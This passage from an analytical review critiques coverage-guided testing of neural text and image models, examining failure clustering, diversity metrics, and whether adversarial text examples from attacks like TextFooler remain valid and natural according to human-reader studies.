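The original networks had 0% accuracy on all these images because the clusters contain only errors. Retraining clearly helped most within the same cluster, so the clusters are not arbitrary.

A shared label could explain part of the gap, though. If a cluster consists of cat images misclassified as dogs, retraining adds many doubtful images labeled "cat", which may make the network more likely to predict "cat" whatever caused the original error. Ten classes allow 90 confusions of one class with another, close to the number of clusters in some of the networks. A good control would be to retrain on the same number of misclassified cat images from other clusters. The improvement on other clusters also needs a control. Aghababaeyan and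 colleagues suggest that correcting one fault partly corrects related ones, but retraining on the original data alone might also change the predictions for many borderline images.

The method also doesn't count isolated failures. The researchers deleted the images HDBSCAN had classified as noise, between 56 and 213 test images per network. Some may be the only examples of a rare fault. This could put coverage at a disadvantage, because a criterion that favors unusual activations may be especially likely to find isolated cases.

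### What would change with text

The same procedure could work on text if a sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, replaced VGG-16. But such encoders mainly group sentences by subject. Suppose a classifier mislabels a film review and a hotel review because it mishandles the negation in "not bad at all". The encoder may put these two failures in different clusters, although they have the same cause. It may also group two reviews of the same horror film, although the classifier mislabeled one because of a double negative and the other because of sarcasm. The number of clusters would then partly measure how many subjects the failures cover.

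Researchers could use CheckList to test the clustering, because each template is written to test one ability. They could mix failures from the templates on negation, names and changes of opinion, remove the template labels, and see whether the clusters match the templates. The clustering would fail the test if it grouped the failures by subject instead, such as airlines and restaurants. Retraining could provide a further check, but sentiment has only two classes, so all misclassified negative reviews have the same true and predicted labels. Controlling for these labels would therefore matter even more than it does with images.

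### How many reviews the failures came from

Huang and colleagues counted how many different starting inputs led to the failures testRNN found, but they did not cluster the failures. The table compares random mutation with mutation aimed at uncovered conditions. Each method began with 200 inputs and altered them repeatedly.

| Model | Adversarial examples, random | Adversarial examples, targeted | Starting inputs affected, random | Starting inputs affected, targeted |
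|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 226 | 244 | 18 | 32 |
| Film reviews | 308 | 367 | 88 | 97 |
| Molecules | 812 | 834 | 190 | 194 |
| Video | 3,613 | 4,201 | 112 | 156 |

For digits, the number of affected inputs rose by 78%, while the number of adversarial examples rose by only 8%. For video, the increases were 39% and 16%. Targeting seems to have spread the failures over more inputs in these two models. But these are also the models in which targeted mutation made larger changes, and a larger change can alter an image's classification when a small one doesn't.

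Film reviews show the opposite pattern. Targeting produced 19% more adversarial examples than random mutation but affected only 10% more reviews, so the average number of adversarial versions per affected review rose from 3.5 to 3.8. On text, targeting mostly produced more failures from reviews that had already yielded failures under random mutation, or from similar ones.

The counts don't determine how far the two sets of reviews overlap. If both methods used the same 200 reviews, the 88 and 97 affected reviews could have anywhere from none to 88 in common. For molecules, the overlap must be large, because sets of 190 and 194 out of 200 share at least 184, or 92% of the total. Publishing the list of affected reviews would have shown the overlap for text without further experiments.

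Counting starting inputs is also only a rough way to count faults. Ten reviews may all fail because the model doesn't recognise one synonym, and a single review may fail for several reasons.

### Directions around a digit

Huang and colleagues claim more directly that testRNN finds a more varied set of adversarial examples than attacks that follow the gradient. To measure this, they collected equally large sets of adversarial examples around the same digit $x_0$ and compared the directions in which the pixels had changed:

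$$\text{diversity} = -\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\cos(x_i - x_0,\; x_j - x_0)$$

The cosine is 1 for two changes in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. If $u_i$ is the direction of each change, scaled to length 1, the formula becomes

$$\text{diversity} = -\left\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i\right\|^2$$

The value is therefore −1 if all changes point the same way and 0 if they cancel out. (The paper gives the upper limit as 1, which the formula can't reach.)

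| Starting digit | testRNN | DeepStellar | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.277 | −0.468 | −0.598 |
| 2 | −0.289 | −0.438 | −0.556 |

testRNN has the most varied directions for both digits. This measure uses only the pixels, so it is independent of the coverage that testRNN maximises. But the comparison covers just two images and no text, and it lacks the most important baseline, testRNN's own random mutation.

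Random mutation would probably have scored about the same. testRNN alters digits by adding random noise and keeping each pixel between black and white. A black pixel can only become lighter and a white one only darker, so the changes in any two noisy copies point partly in the same direction. Without these limits, the changes would be almost at right angles, and the diversity of a large set would be close to 0. For an image with only black and white pixels, the expected cosine between two changes is $1/\pi$, or about 0.32, which gives a diversity of about −0.32. Grey pixels bring it closer to 0. The published values of −0.277 and −0.289 are what we would expect from a single round of unguided noise on a digit with a few grey pixels.

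Examples that lie in varied directions from the original can still produce the same error. All the examples around a handwritten 4 might be misread as 9, which a developer would probably see as one weakness. The measure also ignores distance. In a plot of the same examples, DeepStellar's were widely scattered and mostly far from the original digit, although their directions were less varied.

### When coverage is the measure of variety

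The study also uses coverage itself as a sign of variety. Huang and colleagues argue that their criteria complement neuron coverage because a suite with full neuron coverage of the film-review model meets none of their boundary or step-wise conditions and only 2% of their temporal ones. But they had first reduced the suite to the smallest one that still had full neuron coverage. A few reviews can be enough for that, and such a small suite can't meet many conditions of any other kind.

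Judging a suite by criteria that did not guide it is more informative. Huang and colleagues applied DeepStellar's criteria to testRNN's digits. Random and targeted mutation both reached 78% state coverage, and transition coverage was 63% with random mutation and 64% with targeted mutation. Targeting had raised coverage on testRNN's own three criteria from between 57% and 70% to 100%, but it made the suite hardly more varied by DeepStellar's criteria. Both suites had again been reduced in size, which could hide a difference. Still, this result suggests that maximising a criterion mainly produces the kind of variety it measures.

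### Different changes, similar errors

Guo and colleagues make a similar claim for RNN-Test, which follows gradients inside a recurrent network. Earlier work had concluded that guiding a search by neuron coverage adds little, because it changes inputs in much the same way as an ordinary attack. Guo and colleagues replied that their state coverage leads to different changes. For one input per model, they recorded the changes each search proposed and plotted them with t-SNE, a method that places similar lists of numbers close together on a flat map. The changes from searches that used coverage, an attack or both did not form any obvious common group.

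This evidence has the advantage of not depending on coverage values. But it is a picture, with no measure of similarity and no comparison with repeated runs of the same search. Distances between groups on such a map can also be misleading, because t-SNE mainly preserves which points are close neighbours.

With text, different proposed changes can produce the same sentence, because the program has to replace a word or letter with the nearest available one. In one of the paper's examples, the spelling corrector received a sentence containing "theocean" and correctly returned "the ocean". The FGSM search, which did not use coverage, and DLFuzz, which used neuron coverage, both changed the input to "theootean", and the corrector returned "the otean". RNN-Test changed it to "theoKcean", and the corrector returned "the cocean". RNN-Test found a different input, but in all three cases the corrector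 inserted the missing space and failed to restore the misspelt word.

Another sentence contained "islike", which the corrector had split into "is like". For the FGSM version, it produced "is liee", with the space restored. For the DLFuzz and RNN-Test versions, it produced "issle" and "istle", missing both the space and the spelling. This could be a second kind of error, and both searches that found it used coverage. Two hand-picked sentences can't establish a pattern, but researchers could have sorted all the outputs this way and counted the kinds of error each search produced.

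### Coverage and varied text

Coverage responds to the variety of a suite's inputs. Ren and colleagues tested this on transformers with three suites. The first contained 5,000 different texts. The second was the same size but contained only a small sample of those texts and many slightly altered copies of them. The third was larger and contained even more copies of texts from such a sample. (The paper gives the sample as 10% of the texts in one place and as 100 texts, or 2%, in another.) The researchers expected the different texts to have the highest coverage, followed by the larger set of copies and then the smaller one.

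The table shows the results for NBC, which counts activations outside the training range, on the classification tasks.

| Model | 5,000 different texts | Larger set of copies | 5,000 texts, mostly copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 45.0% | 36.2% | 26.3% |
| BERT | 49.6% | 42.2% | 32.3% |
| T5 | 49.7% | 34.1% | 26.7% |

Ren and colleagues report the expected order in 44 of 56 cases across all criteria, models and tasks, but their tables contain only 55 cases and show that order in 43. They counted NLC+ on T5 as a success by mistake, since it was 0.479 for the different texts and 0.481 for the larger set of copies.

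The comparison between the two suites of equal size is clearer, and coverage did even better on it. The suite of different texts had higher coverage in 52 of the 55 cases, and the other three were ties in which neuron coverage had already reached at least 99%. NLC got the full order right in only one of five attempts, but it ranked the different texts higher every time. Its errors came from ranking the larger set of copies below the smaller one, and it isn't obvious that extra copies of the same few texts should count as greater variety.

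The alterations themselves also seem to raise NBC. If about 5,000 or 6,000 texts set the activation ranges, as estimated earlier, 500 ordinary texts should reach an NBC of 8% or 9%. The 5,000-text suites based on such a sample reached 26% to 32%, so most of their coverage probably came from odd spellings and substituted words.

These results seem to conflict with those of Aghababaeyan and colleagues, who found no correlation between coverage and diversity on images. This is probably because their suites differed much less in diversity. They compared random suites of natural images, which all have roughly the same variety, whereas Ren and colleagues compared thousands of different texts with copies of a few. Coverage can show that a suite is extremely repetitive, but it may not help a tester choose between two reasonable suites.

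### Balanced classes

Ren and colleagues also tested whether coverage is higher for a balanced mix of classes. They started with 2,500 texts from one class, then added 2,500 more from either that class or another. Coverage rose either way, but it rose more with the new class in 30 of 33 cases. On Llama-2, for instance, NBC increased from 31.3% to 32.7% with more texts from the same class and to 45.0% with texts from the new one.

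The same is true of criteria for recurrent networks. Huang and colleagues generated 5,000 tests from 100 film reviews that were either all of one sentiment or a mix of both. Temporal coverage rose from 24% with one sentiment to 64% with both, and boundary coverage from 23% to 81%. Neuron coverage was 100% for both suites, so it couldn't distinguish them.

Ren and colleagues suggest using coverage to choose a balanced set of texts when the budget for labelling is small. But a tester can get most of that balance with less computation by choosing equal numbers of texts from each predicted class. The predictions are sometimes wrong, but coverage is computed from the same model and doesn't use the true labels either. Coverage would have to improve on this method to justify the extra computation.

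### Varied inputs without varied failures

The suites that ranked highest in these experiments contained no failures, because Ren and colleagues selected only texts that the model classified correctly, both for the suite of 5,000 different texts and for the suites with one or two classes. The model did not have to classify the copies correctly, so the repetitive suites may have contained more failures than the varied one. The experiments support coverage as a measure of variety among inputs, but they can't show whether it also measures variety among failures.

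A suite's inputs can be more or less varied than the faults it exposes, because inputs differ in many ways unrelated to why a model fails. A thousand reviews of films, hotels and phones are varied, but if the model fails only on the sarcastic ones, they reveal one fault. Two nearly identical sentences can reveal two faults if one contains a typo that the model can't read and the other contains a name that it associates with negative reviews.

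Ren and colleagues conclude from their mutation experiment that coverage expands the search for adversarial examples. They also interpret a larger drop in translation and summary quality as a sign that coverage reveals failures random mutation tends to miss. Both results measure only the number or severity of failures, so the 456 additional adversarial texts from the combined search could all be further variants of sentences that random mutation had already turned into adversarial examples.

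### Combining uncertainty with variety

Ranking texts by uncertainty finds many failures early, but many of them can be similar. If a classifier's predictions are uncertain for every review with a double negative, the top of the ranking may contain little else. A tester could instead choose texts that are both uncertain and different from one another. The previous section's score for ambiguous and atypical texts doesn't ensure this variety, because it rates each text separately and would give 50 near-copies almost the same score.

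The geometric diversity that Aghababaeyan and colleagues used on images could serve as the measure of variety. If the rows of a table $V$ contain the features of the chosen inputs, their diversity is the determinant

$$G = \det(VV^T)$$

This is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. For two texts with feature lists of length 1 and a cosine of $c$ between them, it is $1-c^2$, so near-copies score almost 0. Multiplying each text's features by its uncertainty $q$ combines the two aims:

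$$G_q = q_1^2\, q_2^2\,(1-c^2)$$

Suppose a tester has already chosen a review with a DeepGini value of 0.50 and is deciding between two candidates for the next one. The first has a value of 0.48 but is almost a copy of the chosen review, with a cosine similarity of 0.95. The second has a value of only 0.30 and a cosine similarity of 0.20. The combined score is about 0.006 for the pair with the first candidate and 0.022 for the pair with the second, so the tester would choose the second, which is less uncertain but more distinctive.

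The determinant is 0 if a suite contains an exact duplicate or has more texts than features, although a suite of a few hundred labelled texts would usually have fewer texts than features. The features also come from an encoder, so the method may choose texts that differ in subject rather than in cause of failure. Coverage could replace the determinant. The tester would then choose, from the most uncertain texts, those that cover the most new units. This would be a more modest task for coverage than finding failures by itself, and it would suit coverage's sensitivity to repetition.

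### A fair comparison on text

A labeled dataset of film reviews would be enough to test whether coverage finds different faults. The IMDB collection has 25,000 test reviews, and a model with 84% accuracy would misclassify about 4,000 of them. Researchers would hide the labels from every selection method and give each method the same budget, for example 200 reviews. They would have to choose the coverage criterion and its threshold beforehand, using another dataset.

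The comparison should include these selections:

- 200 random reviews;
- the 200 most uncertain reviews;
- 200 reviews chosen by coverage;
- the 100 most uncertain reviews and 100 chosen by coverage;
- the 100 most uncertain reviews and 100 random ones;
- 200 reviews chosen for both uncertainty and variety, as in the determinant above.

The researchers would cluster all 4,000 or so misclassified reviews before looking at which ones each method selected. The clustering must not use the tested model's activations, which would favour coverage, or its probabilities, which would favour uncertainty. It should also use a different encoder from the one that measures variety. People who don't know which method chose a review could then read a sample from each cluster and judge whether the errors have a common cause. Failures that fall outside every cluster should be counted as possible separate faults,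 and a second count should leave them out.

For each selection, the researchers would report how many faults it found, how many of those no other selection found, and how many it shared with the others. They would average these counts over several trained models and repeat the comparison with coarser and finer clusters. The most important comparison is between the two mixed selections, which add 100 reviews to the uncertain ones, chosen either by coverage or at random. If the reviews chosen by coverage add more new faults, coverage exposes failures that a tester would otherwise miss. If both add the same number, choosing reviews at random would work as well and require no access to the model's neurons.

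## Are the failing inputs natural text?

Failing inputs are often not natural text, and some aren't failures at all. In a survey of 378 people, readers gave the assumed label to 72% of reviews altered by attack programs, compared with 89% of unaltered reviews. They also suspected that a computer had changed most of the altered reviews. The coverage studies rely on similar attacks and mutations, and most didn't have readers check the results.

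Suppose a classifier correctly labels "The food was not good" as negative. A program deletes "not", the prediction changes to positive, and the experiment counts this as an adversarial example. But the new prediction is correct, because the deletion reversed the meaning. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, a survey study by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), calls an altered text valid if people would still give it the original label, and natural if it seems to have been written by a person. "The food was gargantuan not good" is valid but not natural. If it fools the model, the failure is real, but fixing it helps little because hardly anyone would write that sentence.

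Security is a partial exception, since an attacker will deliberately write odd text if it gets past a filter. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that even then the text usually has to convince a human. For example, a fake news story about a "Donald Hobo" may evade the detector, but it won't mislead many readers.

### Failures weighted by use

Reliability engineers call the distribution of inputs that a system meets in use its operational profile. If $p(x)$ is the probability of meeting text $x$, and $e(x)$ is 1 when the model gets it wrong and 0 otherwise, then

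$$\text{failure rate in use} = \sum_x p(x)\,e(x)$$

Suppose a model misreads "not bad", which appears in one review in 200, and also misreads 10,000 strange strings that together appear once in a million reviews. A search could easily report five failures involving "not bad" and thousands involving the strange strings. Yet fixing "not bad" would lower the failure rate by 0.5 percentage points, while fixing all the strange strings would lower it by 0.0001 points.

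Huang and colleagues distinguish debug testing, which searches for failures, from operational testing, which uses typical inputs to establish how reliable the system is. They class coverage-guided testing as debug testing, but want its tests to come from common regions of the operational profile. They point out that a program typing random letters would generate very diverse texts, so diversity only makes sense together with naturalness. They consider varied tests especially valuable when the operational profile is unknown or changing.

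### What the usual measures miss

Perplexity measures how predictable a language model finds a text. For $n$ words it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big)$$

so a text in which every word had a probability of 1/100 has a perplexity of 100. Low perplexity suggests fluent text, but fluent text can have the wrong meaning. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give the example of changing Shakespeare's "summer's day" to "winter's day". Conversely, a genuine review full of slang and the names of dishes may have high perplexity.

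Embedding similarity measures how close two sentences are by comparing the lists of numbers, or embeddings, that an encoder computes for them. "The food was good" and "The food was not good" have the same subject and almost the same words, so their embeddings may be very similar. Morris and colleagues had to raise the minimum sentence similarity to 0.98, out of a maximum of 1, before people generally agreed that an attack preserved the meaning. They also raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9.

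Counting edits is simpler, but a single edit can reverse a review's meaning, as when one attack changed "riveting" to "baffling". Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of words altered and whether readers gave the expected label, although heavily altered texts seemed less clear and more suspicious.

Distance from the seed, the text before mutation, has the same weakness. Huang and colleagues limit this distance to 0.05 for film reviews, so roughly 5% of the words may change. That allows ten changes in a 200-word review, and one of them could reverse a sentence's meaning by adding or removing "not".

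Grammar checkers find some damage that these measures miss, but they also overlook a lot. The free checker LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the altered reviews in the survey, while readers who saw each altered review beside its original said 40.6% contained new errors. A sentence can also be grammatical but strange. For example, one attack changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction".

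Human judgement is the best available standard, but the answers depend on the question asked. Morris and colleagues warn against asking whether two texts are "similar", because people may say yes when only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed. In the survey, readers also mislabelled 11% of the unaltered reviews and suspected 21% of them of being computer-altered, so figures for altered texts are hard to interpret without figures for the originals.

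### What readers made of the attacks

Morris and colleagues examined two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. They asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the 4 that the researchers required. Across both attacks, 38% of the altered texts contained more grammatical errors than their originals. Some were errors people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick". Judges could tell altered film-review sentences from real ones with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

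The researchers then built a stricter version of TextFooler with the higher similarity limits and a grammar check. On five datasets, its success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. Removing only the limit on word similarity raised the rate to 53–87%, while removing only the grammar check added less than two points. So most of the original successes depended on loosely related words. Some of those successes may still have been valid, because a strict limit also rejects good substitutions. Some failures still occurred under the stricter rules, including a review whose prediction flipped from negative to positive when "Skip the film" became "Skip the films".

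Attack developers have often run their own checks. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, used 100 sentences per task and two judges for each question. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) and *AdvExpander* (2020) each had three people judge every example, and *AdvExpander* also included TextFooler's examples for comparison. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) tested 200 examples from each of two datasets. The table shows how often the judges chose the label that the attack assumed.

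| Study | Attack | Texts | Expected label |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* | its own | film reviews | 94% |
| *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* | its own | sentence pairs | 91% |
| *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* | its own | news | 77% |
| *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* | its own | sentence pairs | 84% |
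| *AdvExpander* | TextFooler | question pairs | 71.5% |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | TextFooler | short reviews | 85.9% |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | nine attacks | short reviews | 71.9% |

TextFooler's two results suggest that validity depends on the task. On reviews, its examples were not significantly harder to label than the originals. On question pairs, *AdvExpander* attributes the invalid examples to poor synonyms, such as "mechanised" for "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer". That swap would not change a review's sentiment, but it can change a question's meaning.

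The nine attacks in the survey also differed widely. Readers gave the expected label to 87.5% of the examples from the best attack, but to only 55.4% from each of the two worst, BAE and CLARE. Guessing would give 50%. Readers also mislabelled some originals, so the overall figure doesn't mean that 28% of the examples changed meaning. If readers were as reliable on altered reviews as on originals, and every invalid review had its sentiment fully reversed, about 22% were invalid. If the invalid reviews were instead so unclear that readers guessed, about 44% were invalid.

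The survey may overstate the problem. The questionnaire told participants that a program might have altered the texts, which invites suspicion, and no text was longer than 50 words. A long review leaves the reader many unaltered words to judge by, which may partly explain the 94% in the first row of the table. The survey also gave heavy and light alterations equal weight, regardless of how often the attacks produce each kind. Even so, the alterations were conspicuous. Readers suspected 60% of the altered reviews, compared with 21% of the originals, and rated the clarity of the altered reviews at 2.60 out of 4, compared with 3.44 for the originals.

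One surprising result may come from miscoded answers. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that readers were less suspicious of texts in which they saw grammar errors. The questionnaire asked whether a text respects grammar rules, so if "yes" was counted as an error, the correct result would be the opposite. This mistake would also explain why CLARE's texts had the most errors when readers saw them alone but the fewest new errors when readers also saw the originals.

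### What the coverage studies checked

Ren and colleagues used three attacks: TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms, DeepWordBug, which misspells them, and TextBugger, which does both. According to the overview by Dyrmishi and colleagues, DeepWordBug's developers didn't evaluate it with human readers, while TextBugger's developers recruited 297. Ren and colleagues describe no such check of their own adversarial examples. In one caption they define adversarial samples as those whose meaning has changed, though this is probably loose wording. If the meaning had changed, a changed prediction could be correct.

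Invalid texts would also affect their comparison between adversarial examples and noise samples. An adversarial example with a reversed meaning may be a correct prediction, and a noise sample with a reversed meaning is an error that nobody counted. Suppose a share $a$ of the adversarial examples are really correct and a share $b$ of the noise samples are really wrong. If coverage responds in proportion to the share of errors, the experiment shows only

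$$(1-a-b) \times \text{true difference}$$

With both shares at 28%, the measured difference is 44% of the true difference. Correcting for this would raise the printed gap from about 0.23 percentage points to roughly half a point, which is still very small. Doubts about validity therefore don't explain why coverage detects errors so poorly in this experiment.

Huang and colleagues claim that testRNN's failures are more natural than those of other methods because they lie closer to their seeds. testRNN's average distance was 0.006 for each of two handwritten digits, compared with 0.012 and 0.010 for DeepStellar and 0.014 and 0.013 for a gradient attack. But testRNN counts a digit as adversarial only if it lies within 0.01 of its seed. Three of the four averages for the other methods are above that limit, so it evidently didn't apply to them, and testRNN's smaller distances are partly a result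 of the limit. The comparison also covers only images.

The mutations that Huang and colleagues apply to text can change its meaning, although they say the meaning is preserved. Swapping two words can turn "good, not bad" into "bad, not good", and deleting one can remove "not". As evidence of naturalness, they print one review from testRNN and one from a gradient attack, and consider the testRNN review much easier to understand. They also report an average distance of 0.103 with targeted mutation and 0.136 with random mutation, but these values don't measure how naturally the reviews read. Both exceed the limit of 0.05 for adversarial reviews, so they must be on another scale.

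The validity problem doesn't arise for the molecule model in the same study. Its input is a string that describes a molecule, and the program rewrites the string without changing the molecule, so the correct answer stays the same. Some of the rewritten strings may still be unnatural if the model will only receive each molecule in one standard spelling.

Guo and colleagues limit the size of RNN-Test's changes and conclude that people won't notice them, but they don't test this with people. RNN-Test alters one word or character in a text, and its average change to a recording is below 0.04 by their distance measure. With the language model, unnatural text scores better on their measure of success, because they count a rise in perplexity as an effective attack. In the "black Monday" example, RNN-Test's dollar sign raised perplexity from 260 to 514, while "black co." from FGSM raised it to 376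 and "black due" from DLFuzz to 357.

RNN-Test's inputs are easier to defend when the model is a spelling corrector, since it routinely receives typing errors, as Guo and colleagues argue. But their program picks the character with the nearest embedding rather than one from a neighbouring key, and a typist is unlikely to produce "theoKcean", with a capital K, by accident.

Retraining could show whether such failures are worth fixing. When Guo and colleagues added adversarial sentences to the language model's training data, perplexity fell from 117.5 to 102.8 on the test set, but only from 122.4 to 121.0 on the separate validation set. The adversarial sentences came from the test data, so if the researchers retrained on those same sentences, the model had seen near-copies of some test sentences. In that case, the validation result is the better guide, and it suggests a very small benefit.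 Morris and colleagues also found little benefit. Adding 7,382 TextFooler examples to the training data slightly lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary film reviews, while adding 825 from the stricter version slightly raised it. Neither set of examples made the model significantly more robust.

Sekhon and colleagues avoid much of the problem because their tests come from CheckList, whose templates usually guarantee the label.

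### Synonyms, tenses and a falling BLEU score

The synonyms, tense changes and repeated words in Ren and colleagues' search experiment may or may not preserve the right answer, depending on the task. Putting "The company will close the plant" into the past tense leaves the topic of a news article unchanged. The same change can alter the answer when a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, because "The plant is still open" may be compatible with only one of the two versions. Repetition is mostly harmless, as in "very very good", but repeating "not" can cancel a negation, and repeating a random noun produces text that few people would write.

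In translation, a mutation can also change the meaning of the original sentence, so the reference translation used to compute BLEU is no longer correct. Suppose a mutation changes "The bank will close three branches" to "The bank closed three branches". The reference is still "Die Bank wird drei Filialen schließen", but the model correctly outputs "Die Bank schloss drei Filialen". Standard BLEU multiplies the match rates for sequences of one to four words. The two German sentences share no three-word sequence, so this correct translation scores zero.

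A fall in BLEU can therefore come from a bad translation, a changed source sentence or both. The larger fall that Ren and colleagues report for coverage-guided searches may only mean that those searches altered the sentences more. They could check this by having a translator write new references for a sample of the altered sentences. If BLEU recovered with the new references, the fall came from the mutation rather than the model.

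### Does coverage reward strange text?

NBC and SNAC seem especially likely to favour unnatural text because they count only activations outside the range seen in training. If the training set is large, ordinary text rarely produces such activations. For example, if the ranges come from the 120,000 training articles in the news collection that Ren and colleagues used, 5,000 more articles of the same kind should reach an NBC of only about 4%. To raise NBC further, a program has to find texts unlike the training data.

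Such texts can be natural. A new slang word, a dialect or a review in an unusual format could push activations out of range, and a tester would want to include them. But a misspelling like "medicwne" can do the same, and the criterion doesn't distinguish between these cases.

The texts available to the tester therefore matter a great deal. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, varied real texts had a much higher NBC than altered copies of a few, so a tester with a large collection of real texts could raise NBC by choosing varied ones, without altering any. A mutation program can only raise coverage by altering the texts it has, and each text it returns to the queue may move further from its original. If the activation ranges came from a full training set, however, real texts would add much less than they did in that experiment, and altered copies might add more than real texts.

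The direct evidence comes mostly from images. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that raising neuron coverage can make images less natural, although plain neuron coverage does not specifically reward values outside the training range. Yuan and colleagues' experiment with harmless perturbations is more relevant because one kind of perturbation raised SNAC, while 10,000 ordinary photographs did not. testRNN changed digits and videos more when it targeted coverage than when it mutated them at random.

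The only comparable measurement on text gave the opposite result, with testRNN's targeted film reviews closer to their seeds than the random ones. This is weak evidence about NBC and SNAC, because testRNN's boundary condition requires a value near the top of the training range, which ordinary text can reach, and the other two testRNN criteria don't require values outside the range either.

Human readers could settle the question for text. Researchers would take adversarial examples from an NBC-guided search and a random one, match them for the number of altered words, mix in unaltered texts, and ask people to label each text and say whether a person wrote it. A second comparison without the matching would show what the guided search normally produces. The results could change the ranking of the searches. For example, if readers accepted the labels of 80% of the adversarial texts that Ren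 and colleagues found by random mutation but only 62% of those found by their best guided search, the guided search would lose its entire lead.
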